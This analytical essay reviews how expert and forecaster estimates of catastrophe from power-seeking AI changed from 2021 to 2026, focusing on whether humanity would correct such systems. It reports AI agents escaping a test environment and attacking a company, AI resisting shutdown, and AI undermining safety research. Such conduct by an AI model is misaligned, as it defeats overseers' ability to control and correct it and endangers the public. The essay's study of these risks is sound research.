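Suppose, using invented numbers, that before seeing a new model someone gives a 60% chance that APS systems will be feasible by 2070. If they are, this person gives a 25% chance of failures that do a trillion dollars of damage and, if those happen, a 40% chance that people fail to correct them. Multiplying these gives a 6% chance of all three. After seeing the model, this person raises the first estimate to 80%. The shorter time available would by itself raise the chance of failed correction to 50%, but public alarm may lower it again. The table leaves the probability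 of trillion-dollar failures unchanged.

| | APS systems feasible | Trillion-dollar failures, if so | Correction fails, if so | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new model | 60% | 25% | 40% | 6% |
| After, with no public alarm | 80% | 25% | 50% | 10% |
| After, with mild alarm | 80% | 25% | 35% | 7% |
| After, with strong alarm | 80% | 25% | 30% | 6% |
| After, with very strong alarm | 80% | 25% | 20% | 4% |

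With mild alarm, the overall estimate rises even though this person is now more confident that humanity would correct power-seeking AI. With strong alarm, it stays at 6% because two of their beliefs changed considerably and the effects cancelled out. The overall estimate alone would not show that the new model had changed their beliefs.

The second forum commenter said that public attention had lowered their estimate, but that shorter timelines had limited the drop. The first commenter's timelines had not changed, so their drop from 30% to 25% better shows how much governments' reaction mattered to them. The first commenter did not say how much of the drop came from expecting fewer trillion-dollar failures and how much from expecting better correction.

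Alarm can also do harm, because a government that learns how powerful AI may become could decide to build it faster than its rivals. More attention would then shorten the time available without making correction more likely, and the overall estimate would rise.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad's later statements differ from the others because he doubts the value of making such estimates. In December 2022, he announced a blog on effective altruism in *New blog* (2022) and told readers in the discussion that he still did not think the risk was very high. He also suggested writing about why the habit of putting probabilities on one's beliefs is often harmful.

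Thorstad has since called his original 0.00002% "too generous", which implies a downward revision, but he has deliberately not given a new figure. In a forum comment about his academic papers, he explained that he does not state probabilities for claims such as the "time of perils" hypothesis because his arguments do not give adequate grounds for any particular number. This hypothesis holds that humanity is in unusual danger now but will be much safer for a very long time if it survives. He prefers to show where an argument fails and let readers decide how improbable that makes its conclusion.

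Some people who think the danger is substantial share this caution. Hinton has put the risk at 10–20%, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes him as calling such numbers "just a wild guess" based on gut feeling. If he is right, a rise from 10% to 15% may reflect a change of mood, and the reasons people give are more informative than the size of the change.

In an interview recorded in October 2025 for the podcast Into AI Safety, Thorstad said the risk was a lot lower than people think, and he named AI first among the dangers he believed others had exaggerated. He was also disheartened by *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others had published that year. He thought they were serious people who could have done better, and that their supporting research was too weak to establish their views.

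Thorstad gave his fullest explanation the following year in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which examined the idea that AI systems will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. He accepted that power is useful but denied that its usefulness determines what a system will do. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe needs the much stronger claim that many AI systems would want so much power that getting it would permanently disempower humanity.

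Thorstad found the usual evidence that advanced AI would pursue the wrong goals too weak. That evidence comes from simple programs, such as one that learned to collect keys when it should have been opening chests. He doubted that a system trained on a large part of human knowledge would go wrong so badly. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

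He also criticised a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They considered an agent that assigns a value to each possible outcome and asked what it would do if someone shuffled those values among the outcomes. Under most shuffles, the agent does better by keeping more outcomes within reach. Shutdown leaves only one outcome, so the agent would avoid it under most shuffles.

Thorstad replied by imagining "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave, and in each of which it does something like counting sheep. By the same theorem, most shuffled agents would choose Dreamland, so engineers could make them safe by offering it. If this wouldn't work because a sensible agent would see all those states as much the same, then the number of available states is a poor guide to what agents will do, and the theorem is little evidence about whether they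 would resist being shut down.

The Dreamland objection seems strong against that theorem. GPT-4o's answer is weaker evidence, because a system can recognise the right choice in a conversation and still choose differently during a long task. A critic on the forum has also questioned Thorstad's general approach, which requires extensive argument for strong and implausible claims before anyone gives them a substantial probability. The critic argued that people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, and that some of Thorstad's own assumptions about what deserves almost no credence are very strong. The same complaint could be made about his 2021 estimate of 0.1% for alignment difficulty.

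Most of Thorstad's paper concerns whether dangerous power-seeking would occur, which belongs to the third and fourth steps. The fifth step, correction, assumes that it has occurred, so a chatbot's good behaviour is little reassurance there. His point about how much power AI systems would seek still applies, because a system could do enormous damage in pursuit of a limited goal without trying to rule the world. Someone might therefore give the fifth step a low probability because they doubt that AI systems would seek that much power, even if they have no confidence that people could stop them.

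## 2022 to 2026: what repeated surveys and forecasting platforms show

Individual researchers rarely answer the same question twice, so it is hard to measure how their views change. Repeated surveys make this easier, because an organisation can ask similar people the same question every year or two. Katja Grace led such surveys of AI researchers for the research group AI Impacts in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Respondents estimate how likely AI is to cause human extinction or something comparably bad, but not how likely humanity is to fail to correct power-seeking AI.

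AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) covers researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine learning conferences. The team added four more publication venues in 2023, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares the two rounds. The team collected the latest answers in December 2024 but didn't publish them until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, gives the main results.

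| Round | Researchers contacted | Responses | Response rate | Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June to August 2022 | about 4,271 | 738 | 17% | 2060 |
| October 2023 | about 20,000 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 |

The expected date of high-level machine intelligence moved 18 years closer in two and a half years. High-level machine intelligence means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The respondents came from one profession but were not a fixed group, so these are new estimates rather than the same people's revisions.

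### Extinction in general and extinction through loss of control

The team randomly assigns each respondent one of several similar questions about extinction. In the general version, respondents estimate the probability that AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In another, they estimate the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" will cause the same outcome. In 2023 the team added a third version, which limits the general question to the next 100 years.

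All respondents also answer a question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, assuming it will exist at some point. They divide 100% probability among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad one.

| Question | Median, 2022 | Mean, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or severe disempowerment, general | 5% | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% |
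| The same, through inability to control AI | 10% | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same, general, within 100 years | not asked | not asked | 5% | 14.4% |
| Extremely bad long-run effect | 5% | 14% | 5% | 9% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents give very high probabilities.

In both rounds, the probability of extinction from losing control of AI was higher than the probability of extinction from AI in general. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. People might also use it to make weapons, for example.

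In 2022, AI Impacts suggested two explanations for the gap. It could be noise, since different people had answered the two questions. Or respondents could have judged the more specific story more likely because it was easier to picture, a common error in reasoning about probability. The 2023 results make noise a poor explanation. In 2022, with 149 answers to one question and 162 to the other, chance alone would produce a gap in the means that large about one time in twelve. In 2023, with 1,321 and 661 answers, chance would produce that year's gap less than one time in a hundred.

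The wording may also have misled people. A hurried reader could take the control question to mean "if humans cannot control advanced AI, how likely is that to cause extinction?" Anyone who read it that way would ignore the chance that humans stay in control, and so would give a higher number. This misreading is closer to the correction step than the intended reading is, but it still leaves out the trillion dollars of damage that people then fail to contain.

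The control question, read as intended, covers the overall probability across every stage of the danger, so its stable median of 10% is no evidence that researchers stayed equally confident that humanity would correct power-seeking AI. The question also has no deadline, unlike Carlsmith's.

In 2023, the team also asked about two things that affect correction more directly. Grace and colleagues report that only 20% of respondents thought it more likely than not that users of AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for the systems' choices. Without knowing those reasons, people will find it harder to notice that something is wrong. For the other question, the team listed eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have in 2043. The median respondent gave only one of them, taking actions to gain power, less than an even chance.

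### Why the median doubled in 2024

In the December 2024 round, the median answer to the general question was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The medians alone could therefore exaggerate how much researchers' concern grew.

Because people tend to answer in round numbers, a shift by about one researcher in 25 was enough to double the median from 5% to 10%. In 2023, 47% of those who answered the general question gave at least 10%, so the median would already have been 10% if another 3% of respondents had moved up to that figure. According to Portfolio, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% in 2024, counting all three versions of the extinction question together. The comparable share for 2023 was about 47%.

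For the same reason, the control question's median was twice the general question's in 2023, even though the shares of respondents giving at least 10% were close, at 51% and 47%. The control question's mean was about a fifth higher, which is a fairer measure of the gap.

The 2024 answers to the control question probably did not change much either. The mean for all three versions together was 18.2%, almost the same as for the general question alone. If the team divided respondents among the versions roughly as before, the control and 100-year questions together must have averaged about 18%, compared with about 17% in 2023. A large change in one would have required an opposite change in the other.

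### Who answers

Some of the 2024 rise could also have come from a change in who responded. The response rate fell from 15% to 10%. If 47% of the researchers contacted would still have given at least 10%, but 10.9% of that group answered the survey compared with 9.2% of the others, the share among respondents would have risen to 51% without anybody changing their mind. A difference in response rates of under two percentage points is hard to rule out.

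Grace disputes the charge that worried people were more likely to take part in the earlier rounds. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people can have quit over the extinction questions. Even if the 5% who dropped out had been the least worried people in the sample, and the least worried 5% of the rest had skipped the extinction question, the median would still have been 5%.

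Activists cannot account for the 2023 median of 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment. The best evidence is that the median was the same among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Only about 10% of respondents said these effects had been a particular interest of theirs. Grace's checks are less useful for judging a small change between rounds, because a sample good enough to rule out a median of 1% may not be good enough to distinguish 47% from 51%.

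Some known biases make the figures too low. In 2023, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely to respond, and those who did respond gave a higher median estimate for extinction or disempowerment. Women were also less likely to respond and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of the researchers contacted.

The team thought that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented in the 2024 round, because these companies now publish less at the conferences it samples from. Some people at those companies are very worried. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, describes interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey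 Irving put the chance of human extinction at about half. Neel Nanda, one of Carlsmith's first reviewers, put it at 10% or more and called that absurdly high.

Nanda's 9% estimate in 2021 was for disempowerment through Carlsmith's six steps by 2070, so the new figure is a separate estimate. It also does not address whether humanity would correct power-seeking AI. Palisade found its interviewees through personal contacts and acknowledges that they are not representative. The interviews show that some people inside the companies hold such views, but not how common those views are.

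### How much wording changes the answers

Over two and a half years of AI progress between 2022 and 2024, the mean answer to the general question rose by 2.6 percentage points. Wording made a larger difference. In the 2023 round alone, the means for the three extinction questions ranged from 14.4% to 19.4%, a difference of 5 points.

The question about long-run effects produced an even lower mean in 2023, 9%, from largely the same people. This is odd because respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, which should, if anything, make extinction more likely. Perhaps having to divide 100% among five outcomes makes people think harder about the good ones. That question also shows the clearest decline in the series. The share of respondents who put at least 10% on an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, while answers to the general extinction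 question hardly changed. The long-run question could therefore be cited as evidence that researchers had become less worried, and the 2024 answers to the extinction question as evidence that they had become more worried.

These effects can be large in questions about timing. In 2023, some respondents gave the probability of high-level machine intelligence by certain years, and others gave the years by which that probability would reach certain levels. The first method put the 50% point 34 years away and the second put it 17 years away. The 50% point was 2047 for machines that could do every task, but 2116 for machines that could do every occupation. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, and Grace and colleagues do not know why the gap is so large.

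In an experiment by Karger and colleagues, college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the question was asked, and were much lower when it included example odds of very unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less easily influenced, but the wording of a question could still affect their answers.

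*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people attending an event at Harvard University, who answered an adapted version of the general extinction question. Before the event, their mean answer was 50.5% and their median answer was the range from 40% to 60%. Most of the gap between their answers and those of AI researchers probably reflects who chose to attend, but changes to the question may also have contributed. The organisers had added a bracketed note containing the word "unimpeded" and offered ranges instead of a blank space. Anyone who took "unimpeded" to mean that nobody would slow or stop AI development may have left out society's response, which is what the correction step is about.

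Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that critics object to the question itself, arguing that attention to speculative disasters distracts people from present problems such as discrimination, lost privacy and labour rights. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers have no proven skill at forecasting disasters, but think the answers still matter because researchers are familiar with the technology. The answers show that some people who work on AI take the danger seriously, but they are much weaker evidence that the true probability is near 5% or 10%.

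Portfolio mentions another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in free-text answers. Researchers can take a risk seriously without it being their main concern, so the same person could give extinction a 10% chance in one survey and write about misinformation in the other.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. LEAP regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public with new sets of questions, and can ask the same people again to see whether their estimates have changed. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), compared with about 15 minutes for an AI Impacts survey.

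The panel first repeated one of its original questions in its eighth wave, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That wave covered AI's overall impact on society, the arrival of AGI and near-term progress in AI, so any revisions from it concern the speed and effects of AI, not whether humanity would correct power-seeking AI.

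In the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panellists estimated the chance that AI would cause more than 10% of humanity to die within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports their estimates for two scenarios. In the first, progress is slow and AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the second, progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

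| Experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The tournament's forecasts covered a catastrophe of the same size, but its AI experts were a different group and gave 12% by 2100 without assuming any particular speed of progress, so these figures are not revisions of theirs. Worry seems to have fallen steeply if the 12% is compared with the 2% for slow progress, but hardly at all if it is compared with the 10%. Neither comparison is sound without knowing how likely the experts think each scenario is.

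The two scenarios show that experts consider speed very important, since their estimate for 2100 is five times as high if progress is rapid. Optimists and pessimists agreed in their written explanations that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt, which supports Carlsmith's view that correction depends on time. However, AI in the rapid scenario is also far more capable, which would make it more dangerous even if people had decades to prepare. The estimates do not separate the effect of greater capability from the effect of having less time.

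Panellists also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster, in which an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among members of the public. Superforecasters have usually given lower estimates than the experts, but they thought a serious accident or attack was more likely.

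These answers can't be combined into a probability that correction fails. If a harmful event has a 62% chance by 2050 and a catastrophe has a 1% to 5% chance, then between 2% and 8% of the scenarios with a harmful event would also include a catastrophe. But the threshold of $100 billion for a harmful event is a tenth of Carlsmith's, and a single accident caused by faulty software could kill 50 people without any AI system seeking power. Panellists most often expected such events to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and recovering from a power cut is easier than taking back control from a system that resists.

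In their explanations, some panellists doubted that a catastrophe would reach the 10% threshold because they expected warning events to lead to protective rules first. Carlsmith discussed this optimistic view of warning shots in 2021. The panel did not estimate the probability of such correction separately.

The panel's most useful question about society's response was whether the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave this a 50% chance by 2030. Forecasters who expected a restriction early pointed to new regulatory powers in Europe and to Anthropic's decision to withhold a model called Mythos, which they took as a sign that AI systems now had dangerous abilities. Those who expected one later thought that companies' restraint would make government action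 less necessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release.

On 12 June 2026, two days after the wave closed, the American government barred foreign nationals from accessing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order did not count because the models were already public. This rule makes the question easy to judge, but it excludes the kind of action that correction requires. Once a deployed system has done great harm, someone has to withdraw or contain it as well as block new releases.

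### Experts who expect disaster soon

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports much more alarming estimates from 272 international experts. In this Delphi study, the experts answered in three rounds in late 2025 and could revise their answers after seeing how the group had responded. They judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 if business continued as usual.

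The Delphi study's definition of catastrophe explains part of the contrast with LEAP. It includes losses of more than $100 billion without any deaths, and the study's list of risks includes inequality, unemployment and environmental harm. Such losses could build up over years without any single event. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, at least one catastrophe would be about 85% likely. LEAP's experts gave about a 15% chance that a single AI-driven event would cause losses on that scale or kill 50 people by 2031. The two groups' answers could still be compatible if many of the 18 risks refer to the same few disasters.

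The Delphi experts also estimated the risks if people adopt practical safety measures. In that case, they still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe, including dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and concentration of power. They evidently thought that ordinary measures would help a great deal with most risks, but were less hopeful about those closest to Carlsmith's argument. Their answers assume that people take the measures and don't estimate how likely that is. They also concern prevention, which comes before the correction step.

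Good Judgment's superforecasters gave a 5% chance that correction would fail, assuming that misaligned AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage. AI Impacts' respondents, LEAP's panellists and the Delphi experts were not asked to make that assumption or to estimate how likely correction was to fail.

### Whether events explain the changes

Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, answers to the general extinction question in the AI Impacts surveys barely changed, and the mean for extremely bad outcomes fell. In that time OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, prominent scientists signed two public warnings, and governments began to discuss regulation. The median doubled only in the next round, after a period with no single event as striking as ChatGPT's release. This timing does not support the idea that famous AI releases made researchers more worried.

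The survey results fit several explanations. The events of 2023 may have made powerful AI seem closer but also made governments seem more likely to act, with the two effects cancelling out. Researchers may have taken a year to absorb the news. Or the 2024 change may come mostly from round numbers and a lower response rate.

Publication dates can be misleading too. The 2024 answers appeared in September 2026, 21 months after respondents gave them. The new median of 10% therefore predates that month's prominent warnings, including a call for slower AI development on 12 September by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It also doesn't capture any change in researchers' views after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face.

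Forecasting platforms update continuously, which might make it easier to match changes in opinion to events than it is with surveys. On Metaculus, a website where members of the public forecast and earn points for accuracy, the median forecast in 2023 was that AGI would arrive in 2039. By 2025 the median was 2031, according to Grace and colleagues. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts also came to expect powerful AI sooner. These forecasts of when AI will arrive don't measure whether forecasters think humanity would cope with it.

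Even with daily figures, a change in a forecast around the time of an event would be weak evidence that the event caused it. If a notable model, law or warning appears every two weeks, every change will fall within a week of one, whatever the cause. People may also react to rumours before an event, and different forecasters may join the site afterwards. If LEAP asks about government restrictions again and the median rises, the American order of 12 June could explain the rise, but so could the months of other news panellists would have seen. Their written reasons would be better evidence of the cause than the timing.

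### Why a market on extinction gives a poor estimate

Prediction markets are supposed to give people a financial reason to be right. Traders buy shares that pay out if an event happens, and the share price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. The site Manifold works this way with play money. The method does well with elections, where winners can collect soon afterwards, but it doesn't work for human extinction because no winners would be left to collect.

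Suppose a "yes" share pays $1 if humanity dies out by 2100 and a "no" share pays $1 if it survives. "Yes" shares cost 5 cents, and a selfish trader believes that the risk is 20%. A "yes" share held to the end is worth nothing to this trader, because it pays nothing if humanity survives and nobody will be alive to collect if humanity dies out. The trader will not buy it at any price and would do better to buy "no" shares, even while believing that the market underestimates the danger. In an ordinary market, a trader who saw a 20% chance of "yes" would value the share at 20 cents and should buy it.

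The market also doesn't pay out until 2100. At 3% interest a year, a promise of $1 in 74 years is worth about 11 cents today, so few people would pay 95 cents for it. With "yes" shares worthless and "no" shares worth 11 cents, people have little reason to trade, and the price may depend on a few who trade for fun or to make a point. Somebody might still buy "yes" shares hoping to sell them at a profit when others become more frightened. The price would then reflect a guess about future opinion, and it could rise without any change in the danger.

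Metaculus members do not trade, but scoring has a similar flaw. One common rule squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event that doesn't happen as zero. If humanity survives, a forecast of 20% is penalised by 0.04 and a forecast of 0% is not penalised. If humanity dies out, nobody is left to compare the scores. Forecasters who care only about points should therefore always say 0%. Many people answer honestly anyway, out of interest or public spirit, but the scoring system is not what makes them accurate.

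A market on the correction step would have the same problem. People might survive an AI takeover, but they could hardly expect a market to pay them afterward. Bets could be made conditional on AI doing a trillion dollars of damage, with everyone's money returned if that never happened. But if the damage did occur, only those who had bet on successful correction could count on being paid, so the price would still understate the risk that humanity fails to correct the AI.

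Prediction markets can sensibly cover events that leave traders able to collect their winnings. Traders could bet on whether a government will shut down a large computing centre within a year of a serious AI incident, or whether a company will withdraw a model after it has caused harm. A catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity is an intermediate case, because most traders would survive it but their money might not be worth much. Answers to questions about smaller incidents would show how quickly people respond to AI systems they can still switch off. They would show less about how people would respond to a system that could resist, because few ordinary incidents involve one.

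## 2024 to 2026: Carlsmith's later statements and newer step-by-step estimates

Since the superforecasters' 5%, no survey or market has produced an estimate for the correction step. But Carlsmith has returned to the subject, and other people have published step-by-step estimates that include a similar step. AI systems also caused several incidents in 2026 that tested how companies and governments respond.

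In November 2025, Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, to help design Claude's character and the document that describes it. In a post explaining the move, he wrote that the technology such companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future.

This may not be a change from May 2022, when he put his overall estimate above 10%, since a double-digit estimate covers almost the same range. The 2022 estimate was only for catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, while the 2025 statement has no deadline and does not specify how the destruction would happen. Even if Carlsmith had lowered his estimate for 2070 from 15% to 9%, he could still have called the risk over all time double-digit.

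He did say that he had become more pessimistic. He had spent much of the previous year working out the most promising plan he could for making superintelligent AI safe, and doing so in detail had made the situation look worse to him. In brief, he wrote, the plan is to get lucky or to have AI systems solve the problem. People would be lucky if they could control superintelligent systems without any rapid scientific advance. Otherwise, they would have to hand much of the research to AI systems somewhat short of superintelligence. People would have little experience with these systems and would struggle to check their work, and some might be trying to undermine it. The research would also have to move fast, under commercial and geopolitical pressure, without the chance to learn by trial and error from the failures that matter most.

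Most of this concerns alignment difficulty, the third of Carlsmith's six steps, but the last point also applies to correction. Recalls and tighter engineering standards work because engineers can study a failure and try again. In 2021, Carlsmith based his 40% partly on the large gap between a trillion dollars of damage and the disempowerment of everyone, because that gap would give people time for further attempts. If the important failures allow no second attempt, the gap is less reassuring, and a figure above 40% would make sense. But he may have meant only the failures of fully superintelligent systems, in which case people could still learn a good deal from the failures of weaker systems. He did not give a new figure for the correction step.

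The dependence on AI help could also make correction harder. After a disaster, investigators would probably need other AI systems to find the fault and check the repair, and those systems might have the same fault.

Carlsmith was also unsure that companies would stop when they should. He thought Anthropic might at some point need to drop out of the race on its own, and he wished he were more confident that it would do so despite the commercial pressure. He now has a financial interest in the company because he decided to accept its shares for the time being. He had given an overall estimate above 10% more than three years before he joined Anthropic, so that estimate can't be explained by what some people suspect, that AI companies talk up the danger to make their products sound powerful.

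### How long people could hold AI development back

In a 2026 essay, Carlsmith wrote that if alignment turns out to be hard, he expects humanity will need "capability restraint" to survive and stay in control. He uses the term for any way of slowing or stopping the development of more powerful AI. A lasting correction would require some restraint, because people have to prevent the next dangerous system as well as shut down the last one.

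He thinks people dismiss the idea too quickly because they judge it by the present political climate, which could change dramatically once AI affects more people's lives. He repeats Yudkowsky and Soares's example of the Allies, who mobilised 60 to 80 million people in the Second World War and spent about $6 trillion in today's money. He thinks it fairly likely that governments will pass domestic rules with real force, including some aimed at loss of control, but he does not know whether these would be enough.

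Agreement between rival countries is harder, though he argues it may be less hopeless than people assume. Suppose extinction has a 50% chance if your country rushes to build superintelligence and gets there first, a 60% chance if your rival does, and a 10% chance if both go slowly. If the rival is rushing, you lower the risk by rushing too. If the rival is holding back, rushing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, so you have a strong reason not to. Each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, and a country that assumes its rival will cheat may cause the race it fears. Carlsmith made up these percentages as an illustration, so the 50% is not a new estimate.

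The main limit on restraint is how long it can last, because governments can watch the supply of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, but can hardly watch every researcher looking for more efficient methods. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. This progress might slow during a pause, or speed up if AI systems do the research. Carlsmith guesses that a large group of committed countries could prevent anyone from building catastrophically dangerous systems for at least a few years, but he seriously doubts they could do so for decades.

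He also thinks restraint could backfire. An international body strong enough to enforce it might abuse its power, and democracies might lose their lead to authoritarian states. Inspectors would have to examine a country's most valuable technical secrets before approving a new system, and some inspectors might come from a rival country.

If Carlsmith is right about the time limit, a strong reaction to a disaster would be only part of a correction. A four-year ban succeeds if researchers learn to build safe systems in that time, and he had already written that this may depend on luck or on help from AI. Someone could therefore be confident that governments would shut down dangerous systems and still think that correction would probably fail. Carlsmith gave no probability for any of this and did not update his overall estimate.

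### How one estimate rose from 3.38% to 17.42%

Liam Robins's estimate is more informative in one respect, because he published an old and a new number for each step, including a step close to the correction step. Readers can therefore work out how much each change mattered. He studied mathematics at George Washington University and had no inside knowledge of AI companies.

Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, took the steps in his estimate from Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate show about AI catastrophe. Shapira lists eleven claims and argues that anyone who rejects the case for doom must accept at least one of them. One is that AI developers have a safe process. Robins found this too vague and replaced it with the claim that people would notice a misaligned AGI and prevent it from seizing control of the world. He treated the next claim on the list, that AI will improve at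 a manageable pace, as part of the same question.

Three of his probabilities changed between the 3.38% version and August 2026. His estimate before any adjustment for other people's opinions started at 37.5%, and the last column shows what it would have become if only that row's probability had changed.

| Claim | 2025 | 2026 | Estimate if only this changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI will not arrive by 2040 | 15% | 5% | 42.0% |
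| Intelligence brings moral goodness | 30% | 15% | 42.0% |
| Humans identify and stop a misaligned AGI | 20% | 30% | 34.1% |
| All three together | | | 42.2% |

Robins became more confident that people would stop a misaligned AGI, even though his overall estimate rose. He lowered his probability that they would fail from 80% to 70% and gave a reason for the change. If he had kept it at 80%, his unadjusted estimate would have been 46.9% instead of 42.2%.

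His reason was that warning shots had happened and people were paying attention. He wrote that people in AI safety had long feared AI might go from harmless to unstoppable in a single jump, leaving politicians no obvious danger to react to. He thought the past year's incidents had disproven this, and he saw AI companies and officials trying to change how AI is developed. He still considered failure more likely than success.

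The incidents show that AI systems can misbehave visibly before they are powerful enough to take over, which is evidence against the most sudden scenarios. But "disproven" is too strong, because the incidents do not rule out a later jump and did far less damage than the trillion dollars that Carlsmith's fifth step assumes. Soares expected few disasters between that level of damage and the death of everyone, so all of these incidents are consistent with his view.

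### Why most of the rise had nothing to do with the steps

In both years, Robins adjusted his estimate to give weight to other people's opinions before reporting a final answer. In 2025 he multiplied the unadjusted estimate by 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters were not worried, and by 0.6 because AI developers and government officials seemed calm. Together these cut it by 91%, so, as a reader pointed out, the final answer could never exceed 9%, whatever probabilities he gave the steps.

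In 2026 he dropped the first and third adjustments and replaced the second with a weighted average of the superforecasters' estimate (60%) and his own (40%). The table combines each year's steps with each year's adjustments.

| | Steps from 2025 | Steps from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustments from 2025 | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| Adjustments from 2026 | 15.5% | 17.4% |

The new adjustments alone would have raised Robins's estimate by about 12 percentage points, while the new steps alone would have raised it by less than half a point. Robins acknowledges this and calls his earlier method a mistake. His greater confidence that humanity would correct power-seeking AI lowered the final figure by about two points, from 19.3% to 17.4%.

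He dropped the adjustments for several reasons. The people now warning about AI included leading scientists in the field, so he no longer compared them with the religious zealots and cranks behind most failed prophecies. Humans could never have observed their own extinction, so its absence from history is weak reassurance. He also decided he had been naive to take comfort in the calm of developers and officials, since people can miss a danger or see it and carry on. A government official had told him in 2025 to ignore their calm entirely as evidence.

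The events of 2026 made him more hopeful about correction, which lowered his estimate, but they also raised it by showing him that insiders were worried after all. He cites the employees' open letter and the companies' admissions about escaped models among his reasons for dropping the 0.6 multiplier. If he had kept it and applied it before the weighting, his final figure would have been about 10.7%. The events account for only some of that difference, because he thought the multiplier was wrong in any case.

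The weighting also combines estimates of different outcomes. The superforecasters' figure that Robins used, 0.88%, is for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, and comes from the survey that the Forecasting Research Institute closed on 10 June 2026, before that summer's incidents. Doom, as Robins uses the word, can include a permanent dictatorship in which most people survive. A superforecaster could therefore agree with him about the loss of control and still give the number that pulled his estimate down. Peter Wildeford, who had taken part in the institute's earlier project with sceptics and worried participants, raised a similar objection in 2025. He put the chance of doom at 20–30% but the chance of literal extinction below 5%, because he thought people might well lose power and live on.

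The two published figures also leave out some of Robins's changes of mind. His original post had a total of 2.76%. He lowered the probability that AI would not try to conquer the universe from 50% to 25%, which accounts for the later total of 3.38%. According to Shapira's *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, Robins went from 3% to 8% during one recorded debate. Arguments alone raised his estimate by five points, more than all the new evidence about the steps changed it in the following year under either set of adjustments.

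### Other estimates of whether people would stop a dangerous AI

A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog published a five-stage estimate in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute restated the stages in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, using wording the blogger accepted. The blogger gives a 10% chance that nobody builds AI capable of seizing power. If someone does, the blogger gives a 70% chance that ordinary training makes it safe and, if that fails, a 70% chance that better methods succeed. If those methods also fail, the blogger gives a 60% chance that people catch the systems misbehaving and stop them and, if they don't, a 20% chance that AI is still unable to defeat humanity. Multiplying the five chances of failure gives 2.6%.

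This is a new estimate, and its fourth stage resembles Carlsmith's fifth step. The table compares each person's assumptions and definition of success.

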